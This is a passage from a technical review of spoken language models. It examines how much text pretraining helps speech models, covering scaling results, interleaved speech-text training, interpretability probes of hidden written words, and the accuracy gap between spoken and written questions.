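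The gain on sWUGGY shrinks as the model grows, from 2.8 points at 125 million weights to 2.0 at 350 million and 0.6 at 1.3 billion. For the largest model, it also shrinks with more speech data, from 2.6 points on 1% of the data to 1.5 on 10% and 0.6 on all of it. One would expect both trends if the text weights mainly supplied regularities that a large enough network can learn from speech alone. But BLOOM does not fit this pattern. Hassid and colleagues repeated the comparison with BLOOM and Pythia, and at about 1.3 billion weights the gain was 0.4 points for Pythia and 2.2 for BLOOM.

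Even at the largest of these sizes, human judges rated the warm start's speech as more natural than the cold start's. They listened to three seconds of speech followed by about ten seconds of model-generated speech, and rated how natural the continuation was from 1 to 5. Depending on the dataset, the cold start with 1.3 billion weights got 3.3 to 3.4, the warm start 3.5 to 3.7, and the original recordings 4.1 to 4.2. The warm start may therefore have learned something about putting sentences together that tests on pairs of single words do not measure.

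### A start from image weights

As a control, Hassid and colleagues trained two copies of ImageGPT on speech, one from random weights and one from weights pretrained to predict the next pixel in an image. With 500 units at 25 a second, the random copy reached a perplexity of 6.20 and scored 81.85 on sWUGGY and 56.39 on sBLIMP, almost the same as the largest OPT model trained from random weights, so the architecture can evidently learn speech. The copy with image weights reached a perplexity of 7.85 and scored 72.50 and 51.84. With 200 units at 50 a second, the copy with image weights did even worse, scoring 54.26 on sWUGGY against 72.22 for the random copy.

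This is evidence against the broadest version of the better-starting-point explanation, that any pretraining makes a network easier to train. It is also evidence against the general sequence processing explanation, if predicting pixels builds the same operations for copying and comparing tokens as predicting words does. It fits the shared structure and shared content explanations, since speech shares grammar and words with text but not with images.

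All of these conclusions are weaker because the learning rate may not have suited the image-pretrained weights. Hassid and colleagues tuned the rate for text-pretrained and for random weights, and the best peak values were far apart, at 0.0004 and 0.00008 respectively. They report no separate search for the image weights. The large drop in performance also looks like a training problem. Every weight in the network was free to change, so one would expect 400,000 updates to remove most of its knowledge of pixels, which is useless for speech. Yet it finished far behind a network that started from random weights. If a different rate recovered the nine points on sWUGGY, the control would no longer be evidence that image pretraining does harm, though it might still show that image pretraining doesn't help.

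Hassid and colleagues do not report the control that Lu and colleagues used for GPT-2, random weights with the same mean and spread as the trained ones. The ImageGPT result shows that some pretrained weights are a poor starting point, but without that control it does not show why OPT's weights are a good one.

### Knowledge of stories

Hassid and colleagues saw no major transfer of semantic knowledge, and the scores of their largest model support this. They built that 13-billion-weight model from LLaMA, a stronger family of text models from Meta. It scored 76.4% on the topic version of StoryCloze, about 14 points below people. On the fine-grained version it scored 55.4%, compared with 52.4% for the TWIST model a tenth of its size and 79.9% for people.

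The same stories are not hard for a text model. Pythia, with 6.9 billion weights, scored 76.2% on the written version in *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (Cuervo and Marxer, 2024). LLaMA-13B could presumably do about as well before its speech training. Training on speech units either erased that ability or left it inaccessible from those units. The second possibility would resemble the result of Gaber and colleagues, whose model kept separate sets of facts for two copies of English with different token numbers.

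The StoryCloze scores can't show how much the text weights contributed, because Hassid and colleagues did not report a cold start on that test. Moshi, a spoken-dialogue model with 7 billion weights, allows a direct comparison on about 7 million hours of speech. *GSLM2* (Higuchi, Fizycki and colleagues, 2026) lists its scores with and without a text start. In this table and the rest of the section, sWUGGY scores cover all words unless noted.

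| Moshi, trained on speech only | sWUGGY | sBLIMP | Topic StoryCloze | Fine-grained StoryCloze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start | 74.8 | 59.9 | 80.9 | 56.9 |
| Warm start from text | 74.3 | 58.9 | 81.8 | 58.7 |

With this much speech, the text weights no longer help with words or grammar. Manakul and colleagues likewise found that warm and cold starts tied on real and invented words. The text weights still add one or two points on stories, so a little knowledge of meaning may carry over. Adding text to the training data raised the fine-grained score to 60.8, more than the text weights had done alone.

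### Small amounts of labelled speech

The gains look much larger when the speech model has little training data. In *DUAL*, Lin, Chuang and colleagues (2022) built a network that answers spoken questions about spoken passages without transcribing either. They fed HuBERT units from the question and passage into Longformer, a relative of BERT for long documents, and trained it to mark where the answer begins and ends in the recording. The training questions came from SQuAD, a written question-answering dataset, which a commercial speech synthesiser turned into nearly 300 hours of audio.

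The score, from 0 to 100, measures how much the marked stretch overlaps the true one. Text-trained Longformer scored 54.2 and an untrained copy 6.1. A conventional system, a speech recogniser followed by a text model, scored 56.7 or 65.7 depending on the recogniser. On recordings of human speakers, Longformer scored 55.9, while the conventional system with the weaker recogniser fell to 17.3 because that recogniser got 62% of words wrong. With 512 units instead of 128, Longformer did about equally well on synthetic speech but fell to 17.3 on human speech, perhaps because the finer units also record how the synthesiser differs from a person. *The Role of Prosody in Spoken Question Answering* (2025) uses the same set-up to study intonation.

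Lin and colleagues gave each speech unit the vector of an ordinary word piece, much as Kao and Lee had done with amino acids. The choice of word pieces made a moderate difference. The score was 54.2 with the most frequent pieces, 51.7 with a random selection, and 46.9 with the least frequent. With randomly generated vectors instead of word-piece vectors, it fell to 8.9, even though the backbone kept its text weights.

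TWIST also starts with fresh random vectors and works well, most likely because it trained for longer. DUAL trained for at most 5,000 steps on one labelled task, while the TWIST models in the table above trained for 400,000 steps on billions of tokens, long enough to learn new vectors. In text, *Oolong* found that more training removed the advantage of pretrained vectors. Limited training data also helps explain the 48-point gap between pretrained and untrained Longformer. A large network that starts from random weights can hardly learn to answer questions from a few hundred hours of speech, so almost any useful pretraining would have beaten it.

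Researchers have also put text-trained layers inside a speech recogniser. In *Are Transformers in Pre-trained LM A Good ASR Encoder?*, An, Zhang and Yan (2024) used the layers of a half-billion-weight version of Qwen, Alibaba's text model. They dropped its embedding and output layers, let each position attend to later positions as well as earlier ones, and put a small convolutional network in front to turn sound into vectors. A new output layer labelled the frames with text, without using speech units. The table gives the percentage of characters wrong on a Mandarin test after 170 hours of training speech, and the percentage of words wrong on the cleaner English test after 960 hours.

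| Layers above the convolutional input | Mandarin | English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2 | 110.0 |
| Random weights, frozen | 37.2 | 71.4 |
| Qwen's weights, frozen | 23.7 | 49.6 |
| Random weights, trained | 15.6 | 15.7 |
| Qwen's weights, trained | 11.1 | 3.9 |

An error rate can exceed 100% because a recogniser may insert words that nobody spoke. Frozen Qwen layers did far better than frozen random ones in both languages, so text training must have built something useful for sound. Frozen Qwen layers are still poor at recognising speech, though, and trained random layers easily beat them. In English, trained Qwen layers made a quarter as many errors as trained random ones, but the random version looks weak. Lin and colleagues used a conventional recogniser, trained on the same 960 hours of labelled speech and helped by a small language model, that got 3.1% of words wrong on this test.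 With better training, the random version could probably have come much closer to 3.9%. An and colleagues do not report a separate learning-rate search for it.

An and colleagues' last experiment is better evidence that knowledge from text transfers to speech. They put Qwen's layers on top of a recogniser already trained on 60,000 hours of Mandarin, then trained the combined model on the same data. Errors fell from 8.98% to 8.35% on general speech, and from 8.40% to 4.42% on recitations of classical poetry, where old words sound like modern ones and the listener needs to know the poem. With the Qwen layers frozen, errors on the poetry still fell to 6.92%. The added layers also made the recogniser bigger, and An and colleagues did not try random layers in this experiment, but extra size alone would not obviously help so much more with poems than with ordinary speech. They don't explain why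 text-trained layers help with sound, and call it an open problem.

### How fast speech-only models improve

If text weights help less as the amount of speech grows, a developer might simply train on more speech. Cuervo and Marxer estimated what this would cost. They trained more than 50 speech-only models, with 20 million to 823 million weights, and compared them with the Pythia text models. In both groups the score *Q* on each test rose as a power of the computation *C* spent on training, until it began to level off:

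Q ∝ C^γ

On grammar, the exponent γ was 0.066 for text and 0.021 for speech. Ten times more computation therefore multiplies a text model's score by 10^0.066. To improve by the same factor, a speech model needs 10^(0.066/0.021), or roughly 1,400, times more computation. This is the source of the often-repeated figure of three orders of magnitude. The figure describes how much more slowly speech models improve, so the gap between the two kinds of model widens with scale. Grammar is the worst of the three cases. The same calculation gives about 500 times for fine-grained StoryCloze and 36 for the topic version.

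Cuervo and Marxer call any extrapolation from their curves optimistic, because scores level off near their ceiling. The Pythia models had also probably trained for longer than was efficient, which makes text models look worse than they are. They advise anyone who wants a strong speech model to start from a text model.

Yet their own best model is some evidence against this advice. It had 823 million weights, started from random weights and trained only on speech. It scored 61.3 on sBLIMP, 78.0 on topic StoryCloze and 56.7 on the fine-grained version. TWIST, which had 13 billion weights and started from a text model, had scored 59.2, 76.4 and 55.4. Cuervo and Marxer's model trained on more than twice as many tokens, but they think its data was the main reason for the higher scores. Nearly half of the data was synthesised speech of simple children's stories. These stories are short enough for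 the model to process whole, whereas an audiobook's plot develops over many more pages than it can process at once.

### Better units and cheaper training

Since 2024 much of the progress has come from changing the units. Poli and colleagues trained HuBERT further to classify the phoneme in each frame, using 100 hours of transcribed speech, and then used the 40 or so phoneme labels as units. A small recurrent network with 26 million weights, trained on about 1,000 hours of speech, picked the real word in 85.2% of pairs when counting only LibriSpeech words, compared with 70.9% using ordinary HuBERT units. This 14-point gain is several times what TWIST got from text weights, and it put the small network level with the TWIST model of 7 billion weights. However, the phoneme labels come from transcripts, so the model now depends on text, and speech rebuilt from these units is less faithful to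 the original.

Labrak and colleagues adapted small text models to speech 51 times, with different encoders and between 125 and 5,000 units, and concluded that 1,000 units or fewer work best. The comparison favours small vocabularies because a network that guesses evenly has a loss of 4.8 with 125 units and 8.5 with 5,000. After 100 steps their models had losses of 4.7 and 7.9, so they had barely begun to learn, and the runs stopped at step 300. The result is useful for very short training runs, but it does not show which vocabulary size gives the better model after longer training.

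Other groups have tried longer units, so that fewer tokens cover each word. Cuervo and Marxer merged common sequences of HuBERT units into single tokens, which cut the data by about 40%, but their models did worse on sBLIMP and StoryCloze for reasons they could not explain. Units about as long as a syllable have done better. *ZeroSyl* (2026) reports higher scores than earlier syllable systems on words, grammar and topic, with fewer bits per second of speech. In *Speaker-Disentangled Chunk-Wise Regression for Syllabic Tokenization* (2026), a speech-only model beat an earlier syllable model on grammar and topic but lost to it on sWUGGY, perhaps because long units blur the small sound differences between words like "brick" and non-words like "blick".

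In 2025, Maimon and colleagues trained a speech model in 24 hours by starting from the smallest Qwen2.5 text model. They spent the last 30 minutes training it on pairs of good and bad sentence endings so that it would prefer the good ones. The model scored 58.9 on sBLIMP, 82.0 on topic StoryCloze and 58.0 on the fine-grained version, beating the 13-billion-weight TWIST on both StoryCloze tests. Cuervo and Marxer's formulas had predicted 56.9, 70.5 and 54.1 for this budget. Much of the improvement came from synthetic stories and the last half hour of training, so the text weights don't account for all of it. But starting from text did change the best model size for the budget. The formulas give a best size of about 66 million weights, while the best model had 358 million. A model of that size trained from scratch would have needed more speech than it could process in a day, but the text model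 had already done part of the learning.

*GSLM2*, which Meta researchers published in November 2026, goes further than other speech models trained without text. Most systems get their units by clustering the output of one encoder layer. Higuchi and colleagues found that shallower layers give better units for telling words apart and judging grammar, while deeper layers give better units for following a topic. They therefore take units from six layers and train one backbone to predict all six streams. Their model has 1.2 billion weights and was trained on 60,000 hours of audiobooks. It scored 71.8 on sBLIMP and 84.5 on topic StoryCloze, compared with 62.4 and 75.1 for a model of the same size that used units from the previous encoder, *SpidR* (2025). A text model trained on transcripts of the same kind of audiobooks scored 71.5 and 89.2.

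Their largest model has 6.5 billion weights and was trained on 6 million hours of conversation. It scores 80.7 on sWUGGY, 72.9 on sBLIMP, 90.5 on topic StoryCloze and 63.2 on the fine-grained version. All four scores are higher than those published for the models in their comparison that started from text weights, and the topic score matches that of people. They estimate that a speech model with the older units would need about ten thousand times as much data as a text model to equal it at this scale, while theirs would need about a hundred times as much.

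The text model remains far ahead on tests that include rare words. One such test uses words from every frequency band and has the model choose between a sentence whose words agree grammatically and one whose words do not. After 60,000 hours the text model scored 85.4 and GSLM2 69.9. The gap grew from 3 points at 600 hours to 9 at 6,000 and 16 at 60,000, although Higuchi and colleagues caution that they built a new version of the test for each number of hours, so the gaps are not strictly comparable.

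## Training on speech and text mixed together

When a text model continues training on speech alone, it receives and predicts only speech units. It can lower its loss by relearning English from sounds, and nothing pushes it to connect the units for "cat" with the written word. Interleaved training encourages that connection by switching between text and speech within a sentence.

*Spirit LM* (Nguyen, Muller and colleagues, 2024) trains a language model on sentences that switch between text and speech. In the example "the cat sat on the mat", a program uses the timing of each word in the recording to replace "sat on" with its speech units, and leaves the rest as text. A marker before each part shows whether text or speech follows. The model then trains on next-token prediction as usual. It predicts "mat" better if it treats the units for "sat on" as it would the written words, and what it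 learned about cats from text helps it predict the units that follow "the cat".

In interleaved training, each word appears as speech or text but not both, so the model never receives a recording with its transcript. A model trained on transcription learns to turn sound into spelling, which requires little ability to predict what comes next in the sentence. Interleaved training requires that prediction because the next token is always new content.

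### An early test of transfer between speech and text

In *Toward Joint Language Modeling for Speech Units and Text* (2023), Chou, Chien and colleagues trained models with 350 million weights on different mixtures of 65,000 hours of speech, 8.5 billion word pieces of text, and 45,000 hours of speech with transcripts. They used the transcribed speech in two ways, either joining each whole recording end to end with its transcript or switching between speech and text about once every ten words.

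The first experiment tested whether a model could match the two halves of a sentence when one was text and the other speech. It split 100 sentences after the tenth word and counted how often a second half was most probable after its own first half. Guessing gets 1%. A model trained on speech and text without any pairing scored 3% when the text came first and 1% when the speech came first. A model trained on speech plus end-to-end pairs scored 37% and 26%, in the same order. A model trained with all the ingredients, including interleaving, scored 70% and 81%, compared with 67% when both halves were text. This last model added both interleaving and separate text, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from interleaving.

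A stricter test is zero-shot transfer, in which a model learns a labelled task in one modality and then does it in the other. Chou and colleagues fine-tuned their models to judge the sentiment of transcripts and tested them on recordings. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model trained without pairing scored 0.35, about chance for three classes. The model trained on everything scored 0.52, slightly more than the 0.49 it got after fine-tuning on speech. A model trained only on speech scored 0.56 on speech, so at this size, learning text as well reduced performance on speech.

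Transfer was less consistent on the task of transcribing a sentence and tagging the names in it. When fine-tuned on speech and tested on text, the model trained on everything scored 25.2 out of 100, compared with 1.5 for the model trained without pairing. When fine-tuned on text and tested on speech, it scored 0.3. With written input, the correct output is almost a copy of the sentence, so fine-tuning on text mostly teaches the model to copy, which doesn't help when the input is speech.

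### SpiRit-LM

Meta researchers published SpiRit-LM in 2024. They started from the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 and trained it on 100 billion tokens. About a third were text, a third speech without transcripts, and a third interleaved sentences from 110,000 hours of transcribed speech. Nguyen and colleagues also trained versions that each lacked part of this recipe. In the table, the column "spoken story, written ending" is the topic version of StoryCloze with the possible endings given as text. Guessing scores 25% on MMLU and 50% on every other test.

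| Version | Topic StoryCloze, spoken | Spoken story, written ending | Fine-grained StoryCloze, spoken | sBLIMP | MMLU (written) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 82.9 | 88.6 | 61.0 | 58.3 | 36.9 |
| Full recipe, cold start | 81.8 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 58.8 | 25.8 |
| Text and speech, no interleaving | 74.0 | 71.9 | 60.1 | 57.2 | 32.1 |
| Speech only | 72.9 | 49.4 | 54.8 | 58.0 | 27.2 |

Mixing in text helped with meaning but did not improve results on more basic tests. The full recipe scored ten points higher on story topics and six points higher on the harder endings than a warm start on speech alone. It did no better on grammar or on telling real words from invented ones (69.0 against 69.5).

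The speech-only version also lost most of Llama 2's ability with text, scoring 54.8% on the written topic test, compared with 98.5% for the original. Hassid and colleagues' results had left open whether training on speech erases a text model's abilities or only makes them inaccessible from speech units, and in this experiment it erased them. The model trained with the full recipe scored 98.0% on the written test, but its MMLU score fell to 36.9%, from Llama 2's 46.2%.

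On story topics, the cold start, trained from scratch, came surprisingly close to the warm start, which began from pretrained text weights. The gap was about a point, probably because a third of the cold start's 100 billion training tokens were text, so it could learn ordinary written English from them. The text weights mattered more for knowledge and for learning from examples in the prompt. The cold start scored 25.8% on MMLU, which is about chance. After 25,000 training steps, the warm start could classify the purpose of spoken requests from a few examples with more than 75% accuracy, compared with less than 20% for the cold start. Interleaving speech and text seems to let a model apply text knowledge to speech, whether it learned that knowledge beforehand or during the same run.

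The scores in the row without interleaving may be unreliable. Eleven of the 13 published scores are identical to those of a different version, in which each written word came with its spoken form. Two training recipes are unlikely to match so closely, so one of the two rows may contain copying errors. Of the five scores shown here, only the 74.0 differs between the two versions.

Nguyen and colleagues also compared the vectors that the network computes for the spoken and written forms of the same words. These vectors grew more similar from layer 2 to layer 20 in SpiRit-LM, but not in the model trained without interleaving. Interleaving may be useful even for systems that only produce text. *Rethinking Speech-LLM Integration for ASR* (2026) applied it to speech recognition, calculating the loss only on the written words, and found that it improved joint training on speech and text.

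### Scaling up interleaved models

Cuervo and Marxer estimated that speech-only models need enormous increases in computation to improve at the rate of text models. Maimon, Hassid and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Analysis of Interleaved Speech-Text Language Models*, asked whether this also holds for warm-started models trained on interleaved speech and text. They built most of their models from Qwen2.5, in sizes of 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights. They trained on 84,000 hours of real recordings and 30,000 hours of synthesised children's stories. In the interleaved sentences, spoken stretches averaged ten words and made up about 30% of the words.

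Training computation *C* is roughly six times the number of weights *N* multiplied by the number of training tokens *D*:

C ≈ 6ND

With a fixed compute budget, a developer therefore has to choose between training a large model on few tokens and a small one on many. Maimon and colleagues trained models of several sizes at each of five budgets. At 2 × 10²⁰ operations, the 7-billion-weight model trained on 4.2 billion tokens was best by a wide margin. For the same budget, Cuervo and Marxer's formulas for speech-only models recommend 463 million weights and 72 billion tokens. Extra size helps in its own right and also because a larger text model is a better starting point. At budgets of 5 × 10¹⁸ operations or less, the smallest model was best.

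They then fitted power laws to the test scores, as Cuervo and Marxer had done. For the same computation, the interleaved models scored higher than the speech-only models, and they also improved faster as computation grew. The fits are rough, because Qwen comes in only a few sizes and some scores may be close to their ceiling. The budgets also exclude the computation used to pretrain the text models. That is reasonable for a developer who can download a pretrained model, but it favors the interleaved models in the comparison, since the speech-only models start from nothing.

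With the smallest Qwen, interleaved training began to beat speech-only training on the story tests only after about 720 million tokens, and its lead grew from there. The much weaker OPT with 125 million weights could need notably more training before interleaving helped. Better text models did not always make better speech models. SmolLM2 with 1.7 billion weights beats Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion on written tests, yet as a speech model it did worse than a Qwen a third of its size. Maimon and colleagues don't explain why.

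Maimon and colleagues' largest run trained the 7-billion-weight Qwen on 15 billion tokens. It scored 88.3 on topic StoryCloze and 66.7 on the fine-grained version, ahead of SpiRit-LM's 82.9 and 61.0, with about a sixth of the computation. Some of this lead comes from the voice, because the synthetic training stories use the same synthetic speaker as the standard tests. When they remade the tests with four other voices, their model scored 88.3 and 60.3, below the 90.0 and 62.8 of a version of SpiRit-LM that had trained for 75% longer than the published one.

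Better speech units and interleaved text seem to help speech models with different things. GSLM2, which uses better units and no text, needed 6 million hours of speech to reach 90.5 on story topics. The interleaved Qwen came close with about a fiftieth of that speech, but it scored 59.8 on sBLIMP against GSLM2's 72.9.

### Finding written words inside a speech model

If interleaving works by linking sounds to written words, the network should contain some trace of those words while it processes speech. In 2026, Sternberg and colleagues used three methods to look for such traces in interleaved models built from Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5.

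The logit lens takes the vector *h* at a middle layer and treats it as if it were already the final one. It applies the model's last layer norm and its output layer *W*, then converts the scores into probabilities:

p = softmax(W · Norm(h))

The vocabulary contains both word pieces and speech units, so the result shows which written words and sounds the vector most resembles at that depth. The method needs no extra training, but it finds only information that is in the form the output layer uses.

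The latent lens compares speech with text inside the same model. It runs many written passages containing a word, such as "London", through the network and averages the vectors at each layer. After doing this for a set of words, it ranks them by the angle between each word's average and the vector for a piece of speech.

A linear probe is a small classifier that learns to identify the word from the vector while the model stays frozen. Sternberg and colleagues trained each probe on 5 million positions in transcribed speech. Probes are the most sensitive of the three methods but the least informative, since a high score might only mean that the probe is recognising the word's sounds, which the vector still encodes.

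The logit lens, which converts a model's intermediate states into token probabilities, was applied to a Llama model trained on interleaved speech and text. For speech input, most of the probability was on speech units in layers 0 to 2. It shifted to text from there to layer 25, then returned to speech units in the last three layers, which the model needs for its output. For text input, the probability stayed on text throughout. The text vocabulary is much larger than the set of speech units, which could cause such a shift by itself, but the pattern was the same when only the 200 most probable tokens were counted.

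The words that appear in the middle layers are often the ones being spoken. Sternberg and colleagues call this implicit latent transcription, because nobody trained the models to transcribe. They measured it by recall at 10, the share of spoken words whose written form is among the ten most probable tokens at any layer and any position in the word. For the interleaved Llama, recall on their synthesised prompts was 62% with the logit lens, 68% with the latent lens and 88% with a probe. On 2,100 recordings of real speakers, recall was 72%, 40% and 89% respectively.

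This measure is lenient, because a typical word covers six speech tokens and the written form has to appear at only one of them, in only one layer. With the logit lens, recall fell to 34% when only the word's last token counted, and to 37% when the written word had to be the most probable token at some position. Both figures are still high for a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, and other words of similar frequency scored much lower on the same measure.

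The text forms gradually as the sound comes in, so "kingdom" first appears as "king" and "white" as "why". Sometimes the model settles on the wrong word, such as "line" for "lime". The middle layers also contain guesses about what comes next. When the prompt was "The capital of the United Kingdom is", "London" was readable there although nobody had said it.

### What produces the written words

To find out which part of the training was responsible, Sternberg and colleagues trained versions of the 3-billion-weight Llama on different mixtures and used the logit lens to measure recall at 10. The "answer" column gives the share of prompts for which the correct missing word was readable at the last spoken word.

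| Starting weights | Training data | Current word | Next word | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Speech, text, one third interleaved (original model) | 61.9 | 23.9 | 41.6 |
| Text | The same mixture, retrained | 48.8 | 15.3 | 26.4 |
| Text | Two thirds interleaved | 49.1 | 15.8 | 24.0 |
| Text | Five sixths interleaved | 2.7 | 1.7 | 4.0 |
| Text | Speech and text, no interleaving | 3.8 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
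| Text | Speech only | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Random | Speech and text, no interleaving | 5.8 | 6.7 | 4.8 |
| Random | Speech, text, one third interleaved | 2.2 | 5.8 | 7.2 |

Written words appear reliably only when the model starts from text weights and trains on interleaved data, and the interleaved share isn't too large. Sternberg and colleagues suggest that the surprising collapse at a five-sixths share happens because the model sees too little pure speech and pure text. But the exact threshold is uncertain, because two models trained on nominally the same mixture differ by 13 points and only one model was trained at five sixths.

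Interleaved training from a cold start did badly here but well in SpiRit-LM, probably largely because of training length. These runs lasted 20,000 steps and used a few billion tokens at most, far too few to learn English from random weights, while SpiRit-LM's cold start used 100 billion tokens.

The speech-only row follows the TWIST recipe, and its result does not fit well with the shared-content explanation of TWIST's gains. If a speech-only warm start worked by turning sounds into words and then using what the text model knew about those words, the words should be visible in the middle layers, but they were visible only 0.2% of the time. TWIST's modest gains more likely come from weights that are easier to train, or from operations for handling grammar and sequence that work without knowing the words, as BERT's did on swapped English.

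However, the logit lens may miss words in speech-only models that a probe would find, because text tokens are never the right answer in speech-only training, which therefore keeps lowering their scores. Sternberg and colleagues ran only the logit lens on the whole set of models, after checking that all three methods agreed on three interleaved models. The collapse of SpiRit-LM's speech-only version on written tests supports the same conclusion as the 0.2% figure, but neither result rules out a hidden representation of words in some other form.

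### Whether the model uses the words

Models with more readable words also tended to answer more factual questions correctly. Sternberg and colleagues compared current-word recall with accuracy on their spoken facts, such as the colour of a banana, across models of different sizes, families and training mixtures. The Spearman correlation with accuracy was 0.70 for current-word recall and 0.65 for next-word recall, where 1 means two rankings agree perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

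They caution that a model may not use all the information that researchers can decode from it. Recall and factual accuracy could be correlated even if the written words did nothing, because starting from text weights and adding interleaved data might raise both separately. Some cold-started models also had recall above zero but little knowledge. They did not run a causal test, which would strengthen or remove the written words in the middle layers and check whether the answers change.

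A related approach makes the hidden text explicit. *Distilling Text LMs into Speech-to-Speech LMs by Matching Internal Text Predictions* (2026) describes a model that takes in speech without a transcript, predicts the next words as text, and uses them to guide the speech it generates. Under matched training conditions, its spoken continuations had lower perplexity than those of speech-only and interleaved models. Training the model's internal text predictions to match those of the original text model also improved its factual scores. So an explicit text stage can help, though this doesn't prove that the implicit one in an interleaved model plays the same role.

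### The semantic hub hypothesis

*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a language model's middle layers place inputs with similar meanings near each other, whatever their language or modality. Speech passing through a text-like stage would be one case of this. The name comes from a neuroscience theory that a region of the temporal lobe combines information from the senses. The paper adds that the model's main training language, usually English, shapes this shared space, so the logit lens can partly decode it into that language.

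Stated as a test, if *a* and *b* mean the same thing in two kinds of data, and *c* is an unrelated item of the same kind as *b*, then the middle-layer vectors *M* should satisfy

sim(M(a), M(b)) > sim(M(a), M(c))

where sim is cosine similarity, a measure of the angle between two vectors. Wu and colleagues found this for English sentences and their Chinese translations, for sums in digits and in words, and for photographs and their captions. When Llama 3 read Chinese, the English translation of the next word was more probable than the Chinese word itself from about layer 17 to layer 31. In Baichuan 2, which learned mostly from Chinese, the pattern reversed. For audio they used ten-second clips of sounds such as a duck quacking, which matched their written labels better than other labels. They did not test recorded speech, so the support for speech comes from the SpiRit-LM and Sternberg experiments.

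The researchers changed the vectors as well as comparing them. Llama normally completes "4=1+" with "3". When they added the difference between the English vectors for "two" and "three" at a late-middle layer, the model wrote "2" and then "+1", which keeps the sum correct. At the best setting, this worked in more than 90% of 846 sums. For images with two colours, they replaced the vectors of one colour with the English word vector for another. In up to about 80% of cases, the model named the new colour and still got the untouched one right. When a model was given an animal's sound and asked whether the animal was a mammal, English vectors also changed its answer.

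These interventions are better evidence that the model uses the shared space than a decoded word is, because they change the output in the predicted way. They do not establish that the model relies on the shared space in ordinary processing, since adding a strong enough English vector might steer the output anyway. The result for the sums is harder to explain this way, because the model also had to adjust the rest of the equation.

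### Separate circuits for images and text

A model may produce similar vectors for two modalities using different parts of its network. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) gave five tasks to three models that read both images and text. Each task had an image version and a text version, such as counting the bananas in a picture or in a written list. For each version, they looked for the circuit, the smallest set of attention heads and feedforward neurons that reproduces at least 80% of the model's performance when the rest of the network receives activations from a different prompt.

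On average, the image and text circuits for the same task shared only 18% of their components. The overlap was almost zero where the models processed the image or the list. It was 12% at the words of the question, although the question was the same in both versions. At the last position, where the models produce the answer, it was 38%.

Nikankin and colleagues then swapped parts of the circuits. Replacing the image version's question-reading or answering part with the text version's, or the reverse, hardly hurt performance. Swapping the parts that process the picture and the list was no better than inserting random components. The models therefore process the two kinds of input differently, but do much the same thing with the content afterwards.

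This is compatible with a semantic hub, which is mainly a claim about where the vectors end up, not about which components put them there. The timing fits a hub less well, because image vectors came to resemble the matching text only in the later layers, after the model had already passed the image's information on to the question. When Nikankin and colleagues copied those late vectors back into earlier layers and reran the model, accuracy on images rose by 4.6 points, closing about a third of the gap to text. They searched many pairs of layers and reported the best, so the true gain is probably somewhat smaller. Doing the same with text vectors usually helped less, so extra computation alone does not explain the gain.

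Speech may also need more layers than text to take on a language-like form. *From Words to Waves* (Ersoy, Mousi and colleagues) compared a speech model, HuBERT, with a text model, BERT, and found that groupings by grammar and meaning emerge in HuBERT's middle layers but from BERT's first layers. *Who Wins the Conflict?* (2026) gave language models that take audio input speech and text that contradicted each other. Speech and text followed separate pathways and converged in the deeper layers, as images and text do. The models still carried the information from the speech, but their processing of the text suppressed it. Copying late audio vectors back into earlier layers reduced the bias towards text without further training.

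## Why understanding speech lags behind understanding text

Interleaved training lets a model apply knowledge from text to speech, but most speech models still answer spoken questions less accurately than the same questions in writing. Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026) measured this modality gap in *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence*, using four open-weight models that accept spoken or written questions and answer in text. Their questions, whose answers depend only on the words, came from a spoken version of MMLU and four reasoning tasks in the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. The table gives accuracy on written questions minus accuracy on spoken ones, in percentage points.

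| Model | Gap on MMLU | Gap on reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 3.3 | 12.8 |
| MiniCPM-o | 7.0 | 7.7 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 43.1 | 2.2 |
| LLaMA-Omni | about 59 | about 12 |

A small gap is not always a good sign, because a model that does badly on written questions can't do much worse on spoken ones. The average can also hide large differences between tasks. Most of Qwen2.5-Omni's reasoning gap comes from Web of Lies, in which the model works out whether someone is telling the truth from a chain of statements such as "Ann says Ben lies". It got 89.6% right in writing but only 52.0% in speech, about the same as guessing. On a navigation task it got 58.0% in both.

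*Entity Binding Failures in Speech LLM Reasoning* (2026), by four of the same researchers, attributes the gap mainly to trouble attaching each property to the right person or thing. Speech encoders pool neighbouring stretches of sound, which may blur the boundaries a model needs to tell "Ann lies" from "Ben lies". This explanation fits Web of Lies well, but it less obviously explains mistakes on factual questions, few of which involve keeping track of several people.

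The gap reverses when tone matters. On 2,420 questions where stress, pauses or emotion can affect the answer, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 34 points higher with the recording than with text alone, and MiniCPM-o scored 27 points higher, though some of the improvement came from how the models formatted their answers.

Training aimed at the gap between speech and text can make it much smaller. In *Closing the Modality Reasoning Gap for Speech Large Language Models* (2026), such training brought Qwen2.5-Omni to 76.8% on speech and 78.6% on text, and Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal to 79.8% on speech and 83.8% on text. After training, both models scored higher on speech than they had on text before it, but their text scores also rose and remained higher than their speech scores.

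### Too many tokens for each word

A written word is usually one or two tokens, while TWIST uses about eight speech units per word. A spoken question is therefore much longer than a written one, and each token carries less meaning. *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (2026) reviews the causes that researchers have proposed, including both of these and a mismatch between speech and text vectors, which point in similar directions but differ in magnitude.

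Much of the extra length is redundant. *Do We Need Distinct Representations for Every Speech Token?* (2026) removed speech tokens partway through a model and measured the effect on transcription. Early layers needed most of the tokens, but from layer 25 onward the model did about as well with 26% of them as with the full set. Merging neighbouring tokens did less harm than dropping tokens at regular intervals, and dropping them at random did the most.

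This shows that the deep layers can do without most speech tokens, but not that the extra tokens cause mistakes. Hsu and colleagues tested that by compressing the speech. They took 178 reasoning questions that Qwen2.5-Omni answered correctly when given as text but wrongly when given as speech. Playing the recordings 1.2 times faster corrected 61 of them, trimming the silences corrected 68, and merging tokens inside the model corrected 26.

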